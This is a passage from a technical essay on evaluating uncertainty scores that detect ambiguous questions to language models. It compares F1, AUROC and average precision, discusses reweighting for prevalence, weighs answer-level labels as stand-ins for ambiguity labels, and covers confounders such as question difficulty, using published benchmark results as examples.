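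F1 also depends on which group the tester treats as the one to detect. In the 10% row, the detector's F1 for finding ambiguous questions is 0.28. If the task were to find the clear ones, the same decisions would get 0.80. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of the paper's main criteria. These were that the true probabilities should get the best expected score, and that a measure should either assess only statistical performance or properly weigh how serious each kind of error is. F1 ignores clear questions that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, which amounts to an unstated judgement about how serious the errors are.

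The cut-off that maximises F1 also changes with prevalence. Lipton and colleagues show that if the scores are accurate probabilities, this cut-off is half the maximum F1. A detector with a maximum F1 of 0.80 on one test set should flag questions with a probability of at least 0.40, while one that reaches only 0.30 on a set with few ambiguous questions should use a cut-off of 0.15. Whether a question is flagged can therefore depend on which other questions are in the test set.

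A partial AUROC, which limits false alarms to a fixed share of clear questions, still doesn't account for how common ambiguous questions are. If a detector flags 60% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones, 86% of the clarifying questions it triggers are justified when half of all questions are ambiguous, but only 40% are when one in ten is. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUROCs partly for this reason.

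### An F1 of 85 without any ranking ability

Lee and colleagues report F1, AUROC and AUPRC, all out of 100, for ShaQ, their method for tracing ambiguity to particular phrases. The F1 is the highest that any cut-off gives. One of their baselines, leave-one-out, scores each phrase by how much the answers change when it is clarified after all the others.

On a balanced set of 150 sentence pairs from AmbiEnt, the leave-one-out baseline has an F1 of 66.07, well above 57.33 for ICE, which compares answers under different clarifications, and 42.20 for semantic entropy. But its AUROC is 49.04, no better than chance. Flagging all 150 pairs would give an F1 of 66.67, and flagging every pair except one ambiguous pair gives exactly 66.07. The baseline has the same F1 with two Gemini models, where its AUROCs are 53.23 and 38.64. It presumably flags nearly every pair, since its F1 stays the same while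 its ranking goes from slightly better than chance to much worse.

The F1 values for ICE and semantic entropy are odd in a different way, because no method could have scored below 66.67 on a balanced set if the search for the best cut-off had included the lowest one. Lee and colleagues probably left it out, so a pair with the lowest possible score could never be flagged. Many pairs would have had an entropy of zero, and semantic entropy's F1 of 42.20 is consistent with flagging only 34 pairs, 23 of them ambiguous. That would give a precision of 68%, compared with 50% for flagging everything, but would miss more than two-thirds of the ambiguous pairs. Under this rule, a method's best F1 depends heavily on how often its score is zero.

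The same thing happens on AmbigQA, where leave-one-out has a higher F1 than ICE (67.77 vs. 65.54) but a lower AUROC (50.43 vs. 60.66). Choosing between them by F1 would favor leave-one-out, even though it ranks ambiguous questions above clear ones barely better than chance.

Lee and colleagues also report results for AmbiEnt pairs with several possibly ambiguous phrases. Leave-one-out does even better on these "multi-span" pairs, with an F1 of 85.36 and an AUPRC of 79.59, but its AUROC is still only 49.11. The likely explanation is a higher prevalence, which can be inferred from the F1. If the baseline flagged everything, then 2p/(1 + p) = 0.8536, so

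p = 0.8536 / (2 − 0.8536) ≈ 0.745.

That would fit 35 ambiguous pairs out of 47. If the baseline again missed one ambiguous pair, the count would be 36 out of 47, a prevalence of 0.77. The reported AUROCs fit the second count better, because each matches a whole or half number of points out of 396, the number of comparisons between 36 ambiguous and 11 clear pairs. Both counts are inferred from the published results, but both put the prevalence at about three-quarters.

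At that prevalence, an AUPRC of 79.59 is unremarkable, because random orderings of 36 ambiguous and 11 clear pairs would average about 78. Another baseline, Ask4Conf-D, gets an AUPRC of 78.13 even though it tends to rank clear pairs above ambiguous ones (its AUROC is 40.40). *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) describes a more extreme case, an image benchmark where 90% of the test images count as anomalies and random predictions reach an AUPRC of about 0.90.

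ShaQ ranks the multi-span pairs well, with an AUROC of 80.05, but its F1 of 86.56 is about what flagging every question as ambiguous would get. F1 therefore fails to show a real difference between ShaQ and the baseline. Comparing ShaQ's AUPRC or F1 across the two sets would overstate its improvement. Its AUPRC rises from 75.71 on the balanced set to 91.27 on the multi-span pairs and its F1 from 73.84 to 86.56, while its AUROC rises by only about two points. Most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the change in the share of ambiguous questions.

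ShaQ's own first stage, which searches for ambiguous phrases, selected the pairs in the multi-span set, keeping those where it found at least two such phrases. This probably explains the set's higher prevalence of ambiguity, since the first stage should find more of these phrases in ambiguous pairs. In the clear pairs that remain, it flagged ambiguity but the annotators didn't. It is hard to say whether this selection helps or hurts ShaQ relative to the other methods. Selecting the pairs with a separate model or the annotators' notes would have avoided this problem.

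### Should average precision replace AUROC when ambiguity is rare?

A score can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms when ambiguous questions are rare. Suppose 1% of the questions that reach a system are ambiguous, and a cut-off catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the clear ones. Only 14% of the flagged questions would be ambiguous, even though the cut-off separates the two groups well. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it would be the same at any prevalence.

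This is the main argument for average precision. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate it with a classifier that catches 60% of positives and flags 40% of negatives. Its accuracy is 0.6 both on a balanced set of 20 cases and on a set with 5 positives and 15 negatives, but its precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33. They think people misread the ROC curve in such cases because a low false-positive rate sounds reassuring even when there are enough negatives to produce many false alarms. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, object that AUROC gives false positives too little weight in problems such as fraud detection, where each false alarm wastes someone's time. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends treating the rare class as the one to detect, so that the common class doesn't dominate the result. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading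 for Highly Imbalanced Data*, argue that AUROC can hide important differences between classifiers when fewer than 3% of cases are positive and one kind of error does more harm than the other.

McDermott and colleagues reply that rarity is the wrong reason to prefer average precision. They derive formulas that put the two metrics side by side. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen ambiguous question, used as a cut-off. Let FPR(t) be the share of clear questions flagged at that cut-off, and let F(t) be the share of all questions flagged. Leaving ties aside,

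AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AP = 1 − (1 − p) E[FPR(t) / F(t)],

where E is the average over the ambiguous questions. Both metrics go down when clear questions score above ambiguous ones. Average precision divides each of these errors by F(t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so errors there cost more.

The second formula reproduces the 0.81 from the worked example if a question that ties with the cut-off counts as flagged. At the cut-offs 1.2 and 0.9, no clear question is flagged, so the ratio is 0. At 0.5, one of the four clear questions and half of all questions are flagged, so the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. At 0, every question is flagged and the ratio is 1. The average precision is therefore 1 − 0.5 × (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.81.

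Average precision can give far more weight to errors near the top of a ranking than to errors lower down, while AUROC weights them equally. With 100 ambiguous and 100 clear questions, if a clear question ranks first and an ambiguous one second, swapping them raises average precision by 0.005. If 50 of the top 100 questions are ambiguous, the 101st is clear and the 102nd is ambiguous, swapping those last two raises it by only about 0.00005. Each swap raises AUROC by 0.0001.

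McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and average precision should depend on what the ranking is for. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how a score will be used. They also recommend it when missing a positive case is worse than raising a false alarm, because the cases most likely to be missed are low in the ranking, where average precision gives errors the least weight. They favour average precision when false alarms are expensive and people will act only on the top of the list, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests.

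By this reasoning, two clarification systems could need different metrics at the same prevalence. Average precision suits a general chatbot that should ask clarifying questions only occasionally. AUROC better suits a medical assistant that must not overlook a missing detail about a patient, because the assistant also needs to catch ambiguous questions with lower uncertainty scores. Ideally, AUROC would be reported with the share of clear questions the assistant would have to flag to reach, say, 95% recall.

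Tuning a score for average precision can also help one kind of question more than another. In a simulation, McDermott and colleagues mixed two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive and repeatedly adjusted the scores to improve one metric. Improving AUROC helped both groups about equally, while improving average precision mainly helped the group with more positives, and in one version the AUROC within the other group fell. Similarly, if a test set pooled AmbigQA, where about half the questions are ambiguous, with quiz questions that rarely are, tuning a score for average precision might mostly improve it on AmbigQA. Reporting results for each source separately would reveal this.

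Other statisticians have defended AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because measuring how well a model separates two groups is a different task from measuring how useful its decisions are. In their view, average precision mixes the two and does neither properly. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations and a biological case study to argue that people see a weakness in the ROC curve because they misinterpret how it differs from the precision-recall curve.

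The popularity of the opposite view, that average precision is better for imbalanced data, is poor evidence for it. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

The two sides agree on the mathematics, and much of their dispute is about whether a metric should depend on prevalence. A metric for judging whether a score responds to ambiguity shouldn't, because prevalence is a property of the test set, so AUROC is suitable for that purpose. Predicting how often a system would bother its users needlessly does require prevalence, and average precision is suitable for that only if ambiguous questions are about as common in the test set as they will be in use.

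On a roughly balanced set, the choice of metric may not matter much. Siblini and colleagues compared how metrics ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets, most of them fairly balanced. Even the two metrics that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, many of the metrics often disagreed about which model was best.

### Balancing, natural prevalence and reweighting

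A balanced test set is a good choice for comparing scores by AUROC, since extra questions in the larger group add little precision to the comparison. Leaving them out saves computation, since ICE can require a hundred answers per question. It saves less labelling work, since someone has to label the questions before balancing the set.

The tester should draw questions at random from each group, because AUROC still depends on which ambiguous and clear questions are in the set. In Lee and colleagues' balanced AmbiEnt set, the ambiguity is in the first sentence for a third of the ambiguous pairs, in the second for another third, and in both for the rest. If one of these types is easier to detect, a different mix would give a different AUROC.

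Natural prevalence is better for claims about how a system would perform in use, such as how many of its clarifying questions would be justified. Saito and Rehmsmeier say that the final test data should ideally have the same class distribution as the population, but that this distribution is usually unknown. The prevalence of ambiguity is even harder to know, because it depends on the annotators' threshold for calling a question ambiguous as well as on the questions. To estimate it, a system's designers could have annotators label a random sample of users' questions by the test set's standard. Without such a sample, reporting precision for several plausible prevalences is safer than choosing one.

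Reweighting makes this possible without collecting new test sets. To convert results from a set with prevalence p to a target prevalence p₀, Siblini and colleagues count each false alarm w times, where

w = p(1 − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p)].

The adjusted precision is

TP / (TP + w × FP),

where TP is the number of ambiguous questions flagged and FP the number of clear ones.

1. Choose the target prevalence. Going from a balanced set to 10% gives w = 9, so each clear question stands for nine.
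2. Recompute precision at every cut-off. With 100 questions in each group, the detector that flags 60 ambiguous and 30 clear ones gets 60/(60 + 9 × 30) = 18%, the same as in the table above.
3. Leave recall alone, because it doesn't depend on the number of clear questions.
4. Put the adjusted precisions into the usual formulas for F1 and average precision, and compare the results with the chance levels at the target prevalence.

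For the eight questions in the first example, a target of 25% gives w = 3, and the adjusted average precision is 0.69, the same as when the tester tripled the clear questions.

A tester can also change the prevalence by discarding questions from one group at random. The result then depends on which questions remain, so the tester has to repeat the process many times and average the results. Siblini and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each of several target prevalences, on a set of credit-card transactions of which 0.17% were fraudulent, and the averages came very close to the values from their formula. Williams also found good agreement between a predicted precision-recall curve and the actual one when the ratio of positives to negatives changed from 1:1 to 1:10. In language-model research, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a version of F1 adjusted to a fixed prevalence.

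Reweighting assumes that the ambiguous questions in the test set resemble the ambiguous ones users ask, and likewise for the clear ones. It can't correct for a test set that left out the most ambiguous questions, as AmbigQA did by letting annotators skip them. It would also give wrong results if the clear questions came from an easy quiz and users asked harder ones.

Large weights also make the result fragile. Suppose a tester reweights a balanced set with 75 clear questions to a prevalence of 1%, so that w = 99. If the score ranks 10% of the ambiguous questions above every clear one, precision at that point is 100%, but it falls to about 7% if a single clear question ranks above them. One mislabelled question could cause that drop, so estimating precision at very low prevalence takes a large sample of clear questions, even if there are only a few hundred ambiguous ones.

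## Using labels on answers in place of labels on questions

Few datasets have ambiguity labels, so testers often substitute answer-level labels, which describe a model's answer or the dataset's list of accepted answers. Such a label may record whether the answer was wrong, how many answers the dataset accepts, or how much the model's sampled answers vary. All three are related to ambiguity, but a score can predict any of them well and still do poorly at ranking ambiguous questions above clear ones.

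### The case for labelling answers

Answers are easier to label than questions, because once a dataset has a list of accepted answers, a program can mark any number of new ones. For the experiments in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), GPT-5 drafted 592 ambiguous questions, and graduate students had to edit 218 of them and reject another 26. Marking the tested models' responses was much easier. GPT-5 did this too, and in a sample of 450 responses it agreed with a human annotator at least 98% of the time on each type of question.

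Labels on answers are also plentiful. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used nearly 70,000 TriviaQA questions with accepted answers, but only about 12,000 from AmbigQA, where people had labelled the ambiguity. Of the 14 studies of uncertainty scores that Ielanskyi and colleagues list, 11 used question answering and only two relied on people to judge the output.

Finally, users care more about whether an answer is right than about whether their question had a second reading. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so testers have to check whether its uncertain answers tend to be wrong. This is a good reason to test measures of total uncertainty against errors, but a weaker reason to test measures of ambiguity that way, because people can label ambiguity directly, if imperfectly.

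### Errors as a stand-in for ambiguity

A hypothetical test set has four equal groups of questions. The model answers correctly exactly when it knows the relevant facts. For now, an answer counts as correct if it is right under at least one reading of the question. The pure ambiguity score in the last column depends only on ambiguity.

| Group | Model's answer | Semantic entropy | Pure ambiguity score |
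|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, known | Right | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clear, unknown | Wrong | 1.2 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, known | Right | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous, unknown | Wrong | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Semantic entropy is higher for both groups of wrong answers than for either group of right ones, so its AUROC for predicting errors is 1.0. Its AUROC for ambiguity is only 0.75, because the ambiguous questions with known answers have lower entropy (0.8) than the clear ones with unknown answers (1.2). The pure ambiguity score has an AUROC of 1.0 for ambiguity but 0.5 for errors, so a tester who used errors as the label would wrongly conclude that it detects ambiguity no better than chance.

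*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* tests its measure of input uncertainty by checking whether it predicts wrong answers. A low AUROC in that test could mean that the measure is poor, or that it works but the model is no more likely to get ambiguous questions wrong than clear ones.

The two tests also gave different results in Cole and colleagues' experiments with the language model PaLM. The share of sampled answers that matched the greedy answer predicted errors on AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.82. But their best method for predicting which questions were ambiguous was right only 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous".

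Staliūnaitė and colleagues' results show that wrong answers are almost useless as ambiguity labels on AmbigQA. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 54.8% of the clear questions and 49.7% of the ambiguous ones. Treating every wrong answer as a sign of ambiguity would therefore flag 50.3% of the ambiguous questions and leave 54.8% of the clear ones unflagged, for an AUROC of 0.53. For the other four models they tested, the AUROC is 0.51 or 0.52.

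A paper's description of its metric doesn't always show which labels it used. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) describes AUROC as measuring how well a score separates correct from incorrect predictions, but then uses it to measure how well a score separates answerable from unanswerable questions. These labels are on questions, but they don't record whether a question is ambiguous. For example, the question "Were they excited?" has one plausible reading, but is unanswerable because the children's story it refers to doesn't say.

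### Which answers count as right

A tester who labels errors must also decide how to mark an ambiguous question, and this choice can greatly change a score's AUROC. Here are four marking rules applied to the same four groups, with the same scores each time.

| What counts as right on an ambiguous question | Error AUROC of semantic entropy | Error AUROC of pure ambiguity score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to any reading | 1.00 | 0.50 |
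| The correct answer to one chosen reading | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Only a request for clarification | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Any answer the model gives | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The second row shows the results if the model picks the chosen reading half the time, which makes half of its answers to the ambiguous questions with known answers wrong. Ambiguous questions then account for 60% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones, which raises the pure ambiguity score's AUROC to 0.63. The third row shows the results if the model never asks for clarification and so gets every ambiguous question wrong. The AUROCs for ambiguity stay at 0.75 and 1.0 under all four rules, because the rules don't change the labels on the questions.

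Cole and colleagues marked answers under a loose rule, which accepted the answer to any reading of the question, and a strict rule, which accepted only the answer to the reading the model had stated before answering. On AmbigQA, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 41.9% under the strict rule, and the AUROC of their best score fell from 0.821 to 0.812. Both drops are small, presumably because the model could choose its own reading. A rule that accepted only the reading the asker had in mind would probably mark many more answers wrong, but it would require knowing what the asker meant.

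*Why Don't You Know?* uses the clarification rule. Its dataset has 539 clear questions with one answer each and 539 ambiguous versions of them with some of the context removed. The five main models it tested each asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and three never did. One of those three, Gemma-3-12b, answered 372 of the clear questions correctly, so 706 of its responses were marked wrong, 539 of them to ambiguous questions.

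Semantic entropy predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which could pass for a fairly good result on ambiguity. But the clarification rule puts 167 clear questions that the model got wrong in the same group as the ambiguous ones. On the clear questions alone, semantic entropy's error AUROC was 0.80. The two AUROCs together imply that an ambiguous question outranked a correctly answered clear one about 71% of the time. Ambiguous questions generally had lower uncertainty than wrongly answered clear ones, so suppose that they outranked those at most half the time. The AUROC for ambiguity would then be at most

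(372 × 0.71 + 167 × 0.5) / 539 ≈ 0.65.

The case in the last row of the table can happen with yes-or-no questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used NCQA, a small dataset of such questions, some of which have conflicting evidence. They treat those as ambiguous, though most have only one reading, and accept both yes and no as correct. All five models therefore got 100% on the "ambiguous" questions in the test set. On the clear ones, Qwen3-14B got 55.6% and Llama-3.1-8B got 16.7%. On AmbigQA and TriviaQA, by contrast, every model did better on the clear questions.

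The published accuracies imply that only 18 of NCQA's 100 test questions were clear. Qwen3-14B made eight errors, all on the clear questions. A score that perfectly identified the questions labelled ambiguous would therefore have an AUROC of 0.05 for predicting Qwen3-14B's errors.

Mistakes in marking answers can also change how uncertainty scores rank. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compared seven scores under automated judges of varying quality. With bad judges, the worst scores lost little AUROC or appeared to improve, and scores that should have come last ranked between second and fourth. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a tester can change the ranking by choosing the marking method. Answer length was among the three best of 14 uncertainty measures in 31% of comparisons when they averaged over several judges, and in 56% when they chose whichever marking method favored it most.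 They recommend averaging each score's AUROC over several judges and prompts. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the standard deviation of their estimates, which could reach 0.04 with a single judge.

### The number of accepted answers

Another substitute is to call a question ambiguous if the dataset accepts more than one answer. Tang and colleagues define world ambiguity this way. The rule needs no extra labelling, and it correctly classifies "What is the capital of Georgia?" as ambiguous.

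Using labels on answers in place of labels on questions fails for clear questions with several right answers, such as "Name one princess in *Frozen*". Tang and colleagues prove that each correct answer corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent clarifications. This doesn't tie the number of answers to the number of readings, because "Who is the elder princess in *Frozen*?" meets their conditions for a clarification even though it picks out one answer to the question, not one reading of it. Counting answers does suit their purpose of estimating the set of correct answers a model can give.

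The rule would fail almost completely on the *Why Don't You Know?* dataset. Besides the two sets of questions already described, the dataset has 539 clear questions that accept any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Counting accepted answers would label all of these ambiguous. The questions that really are ambiguous have no accepted answers, because only a request for clarification counts as right. A rule that required two or more for the ambiguous label would therefore label them clear.

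Under this label, some uncertainty scores might get a high AUROC only because they rise when a question has many right answers, whether or not it is ambiguous. A model that divides its probability evenly among five valid answers has an entropy of 1.61 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two readings.

The count also depends on how thorough the list is. If it includes both "Bob Dylan" and "Robert Zimmerman", one answer is counted twice, and a clear question could count as ambiguous. A missing answer has the opposite effect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "How many levels are there in *Pac-Man*?" The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. If a quiz writer had only the first in mind, the list would contain one answer and the question would count as clear.

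Even when the count is accurate, the model may not know all the answers. Tang and colleagues found that larger models could produce more of AmbigQA's accepted answers, but even the strongest model they tested missed many of them.

### The variety of the model's own answers

The third substitute doesn't need a list of accepted answers. The tester samples several answers from the model and calls the question ambiguous if they differ. This is circular if the score being tested also measures how much the answers vary. Suppose a tester labels a question ambiguous whenever ten sampled answers fall into more than one group by meaning, and then computes discrete semantic entropy from the same ten answers. The entropy is zero for every question labelled clear and above zero for every question labelled ambiguous, so the AUROC is exactly 1. It would be 1 even on a quiz with no ambiguous questions, provided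 the model's sampled answers differed in meaning on some questions but not on others.

Drawing a second sample of answers for the label removes the exact circularity, but the test then measures whether the model's answers vary on the same questions in both samples, which they usually should.

Using a different measure of variety for the label helps less than one might expect, because switching measures can greatly change which questions are labelled ambiguous, even for the same model. Chen, Da and colleagues took the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy on a science quiz and the 10% with the highest values of a score based on the similarities between answers. Going by the overlap they report, only about 24% of the questions in one list were also in the other.

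The variety in a model's repeated answers can also serve as the label when testing a score that doesn't use repeated answers, such as a classifier on the model's internal activations. This test isn't circular, but variety is still a poor label for ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* found that models tended to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently, while their uncertainty rose on clear questions with several right answers. A variety label would therefore miss many ambiguous questions and include clear ones. It would also include questions on which the model was guessing.

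### Using ambiguity to predict errors

Staliūnaitė and colleagues deliberately try to predict errors, and ask whether information about ambiguity helps. It might help because varied answers are a stronger sign of error when the question is clear than when it is ambiguous.

Their experiment works as follows:

1. A model gives its greedy answer to each question and ten further answers at temperature 1.
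2. An automatic checker called AlignScore compares the answer with each accepted one and keeps the best match. In a second version, a small language model does the marking.
3. A small neural network learns to predict errors from one of six uncertainty scores, or from all six together.
4. A separate classifier, trained on ambiguity labels, estimates the probability a that the question is ambiguous.
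5. Two error predictors, one meant for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, are combined in proportion to that probability:

predicted error = (1 − a) × clear predictor + a × ambiguous predictor.

A version run for comparison set *a* to the dataset's own label, 0 or 1. Another variant kept a single error predictor and adjusted its output by a multiple of *a*.

They report AUROC, but their main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers. Take four answers, two of them wrong, which from most to least uncertain are wrong, right, wrong and right. If the system withholds none, one, two or three of them, the accuracy of the rest is 50%, 67%, 50% or 100%, which averages 67%. Withholding answers at random would leave the average at 50%. Withholding both wrong answers first would give 50%, 67%,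 100% and 100%, or 79% on average. The ratio compares the actual improvement with the best possible one:

PRR = (score's average − random average) / (best average − random average) = (67 − 50) / (79 − 50) ≈ 0.57.

A perfect uncertainty score gets 1, a random one gets about 0, and a negative value means the system tends to withhold its right answers first. Published versions use the area under the whole curve, though *Why Don't You Know?* stops where 75% of answers are withheld because a system that rejects everything is useless.

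For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.54 on clear questions and 0.30 on ambiguous ones. It predicted errors better on clear questions for the other four models too. *Why Don't You Know?* found a similar pattern on its own dataset. Semantic entropy's average PRR across five models was 0.59 on clear questions with one answer, 0.43 on clear questions with several answers, and 0.44 on a mix of clear single-answer questions and ambiguous ones.

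A score can predict errors less well on ambiguous questions without being any higher on them, so a drop in error prediction doesn't show that the score can detect ambiguity. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' data, each of the six scores on its own separated AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from its clear ones little better than chance.

Adding the ambiguity estimate raised semantic entropy's overall PRR on AmbigQA from 0.421 to 0.513. The table gives this and three other results for Qwen3-14B. Mutual information, in the third row, is a score based on how much a model's earlier answers influence its later ones.

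| Score and dataset | PRR alone | With estimated ambiguity | With the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Mutual information, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| Semantic entropy, NCQA | 0.086 | 0.533 | 0.968 |

Oddly, the estimates often help more than the labels the classifier learned from. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the reason, but the estimates could also reflect whether an answer is wrong, because the classifier uses the model's internal activations, which can contain clues about errors as well as ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the estimates nearly tripled the PRR of mutual information, while the labels didn't improve it. When the error predictor already had all six uncertainty scores, the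 estimates added only 0.016 on AmbigQA.

The gain from the dataset's labels measures ambiguity's contribution more cleanly than the gain from the estimates does. For semantic entropy on AmbigQA, the gain from the labels was 0.05. The labels barely changed the PRR within each group, because all the questions in a group have the same label. The improvement came from better comparisons between clear and ambiguous questions. The estimates also raised the PRR on clear questions alone, from 0.54 to 0.59.

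NCQA's increase to 0.968 comes mostly from the marking rule. The rule guaranteed that every "ambiguous" question would be marked right, so a predictor could use the label alone, without the entropy, to narrow all the errors to the 18 clear questions.

The size of the gains on AmbigQA also depends on what marks the answers. For the score based on the highest sequence probability, the estimates raised the PRR from 0.483 to 0.512 when AlignScore marked the answers, but only from 0.480 to 0.482 when a language model did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their networks' settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they report results for, and they warn that this may inflate those results. Ambiguity probably helps to predict errors, but less than the headline figure suggests.

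### When the answer is the right thing to label

If a system has to decide whether to show or withhold an answer, the right label is whether the answer is wrong, because the designer wants to know how many of the answers shown will be wrong, whatever the cause. An ambiguity label would be a poor substitute here, since Qwen3-14B got about half of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions right.

The marking rule should depend on what the system can do. If it can ask the user a question, it makes sense to count an unrequested guess on a seriously ambiguous question as an error, as *Why Don't You Know?* does. If it can only give one answer, it is best to mark that answer against the reading the asker intended. Accepting the answer to any reading is easier, but it gives the system credit for answering "Atlanta" when someone who means the country asks for the capital of Georgia.

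The number of accepted answers is a sensible target for a system meant to list them all. Such a system should name both princesses in *Frozen* and both capitals, and it matters little that only the question about capitals is ambiguous.

Variety in answers is a reasonable target for a method meant to predict it with less computation. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite work by Vashurin and colleagues, who trained a small model to estimate such scores from internal activations, which avoids sampling many answers to every question. A high AUROC there would show that the small model's estimates reproduce the original score. Testing whether the original score ranks ambiguous questions above clear ones would still require labels on the questions.

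## Separating ambiguity from difficulty and wording

An uncertainty score can rank ambiguous questions above clear ones without responding to ambiguity if the two groups also differ in some other way that raises the score (a confounder). The ambiguous questions may be harder, shorter, vaguer, about rarer subjects or from a different source. A tester can't detect this from the AUROC, which is calculated from only the scores and the labels.

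### Harder questions

AmbigQA's ambiguous questions are harder for most models than its clear ones, and ambiguity isn't the only reason. Su and Cardie tested ten models on the clear questions, the ambiguous questions, and rewrites of the ambiguous questions that each have only one reading. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting ambiguity with a made-up score that is 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right.

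| Model | Clear | Ambiguous | Rewrites | AUROC of "wrong answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.7% | 53.2% | 55.0% | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.9% | 49.0% | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.4% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.9% | 37.9% | 28.3% | 0.48 |

All ten models did worse on AmbigQA's rewrites of ambiguous questions than on the clear questions, so something besides ambiguity, perhaps more obscure subjects, must make these questions hard. Ambiguity may add to the difficulty. When Huang and colleagues rewrote underspecified questions to fit the accepted answers, performance consistently improved. But their rewrites steered each question towards the accepted answer, while AmbigQA's cover every reading, including ones few people would think of.

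The made-up score does not measure ambiguity, yet its AUROC is 0.56 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Hou and colleagues tested semantic entropy on AmbigQA with a version of the same model, its AUROC was 0.55. Difficulty alone could explain that result. It could less easily explain ICE's AUROC of 0.72, because that would require a larger difference in difficulty or a much finer measure of it.

A tester can reduce the effect of difficulty by comparing ambiguous questions only with clear ones that are about as hard:

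1. Measure how easy each question is once its reading is fixed. For a clear question, this is the share of the model's repeated answers that are right. For an ambiguous question, it is the average share across its rewrites.
2. Sort the questions into bands of similar ease, such as five equal groups.
3. Pair each ambiguous question with every clear question in its band, and count points as for AUROC.
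4. Divide the points by the number of pairs.

Accuracy on the original ambiguous question would be a poor measure for step 1 because testers often accept a correct answer to any reading of it, which makes the question look easier than it is.

This comparison can raise a score's AUROC as well as lower it. In the earlier example with four groups of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 overall. Within each level of knowledge it would be 1, because the ambiguous questions scored higher than the clear ones whether or not the model knew the answers. A score that measured only ignorance would get 0.5 within each level, however much harder the ambiguous questions were. The overall AUROC still matters to designers, because a deployed system has to rank easy and hard questions together.

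Bands also work for rare subjects. The tester could sort questions by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page, for example.

### Questions the model can answer under every reading

A stricter check uses only questions the model can answer under every reading, which removes most of the effect of ignorance. To find them, a tester can use the procedure of Tang and colleagues, who gave a model the rewritten question for each reading and counted the reading as answerable if the model reliably produced the reference answer. The tester would keep the ambiguous questions whose readings are all answerable and the clear questions that the model reliably gets right.

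The check excludes most of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 answered every rewrite correctly for only 21.4% of Su and Cardie's 575 ambiguous questions, which leaves about 123. With those and the 292 clear questions it answered correctly, the 95% margin of error on an AUROC near chance is about ±0.06. For Qwen2.5-7B, only about 19 ambiguous questions would remain, and the margin would be ±0.14.

The rule also favours questions with few readings. If a model had a 55% chance of knowing the answer to each reading, independently of the others, it would know both answers to a two-reading question 30% of the time, but all the answers to a five-reading question only 5% of the time. Requiring at least two answerable readings would keep more of the questions with many readings, but it would also include some questions where the model doesn't know all the answers.

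In the test mentioned earlier, where most existing scores performed close to chance, Tang and colleagues labelled a question ambiguous for the model if the model could answer at least two of its readings. Their AmbigQA set contained only ambiguous questions, so the two groups had similar origins, but they differed in how much the model knew. The group labelled not ambiguous for the model included questions on which it could not answer any reading, and guessing on those could raise a score. The low AUROCs may therefore mean that the scores miss ambiguity, or that the model's lack of knowledge hides their response to it.

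### Length, words and source

To measure how well length alone ranks ambiguous questions above clear ones, a tester can score each question by its word count, treating shorter questions as more ambiguous, and compute the AUROC. For a words-only baseline, the tester trains a simple classifier on which words occur in each question, ignoring their order, and tests it on other questions.

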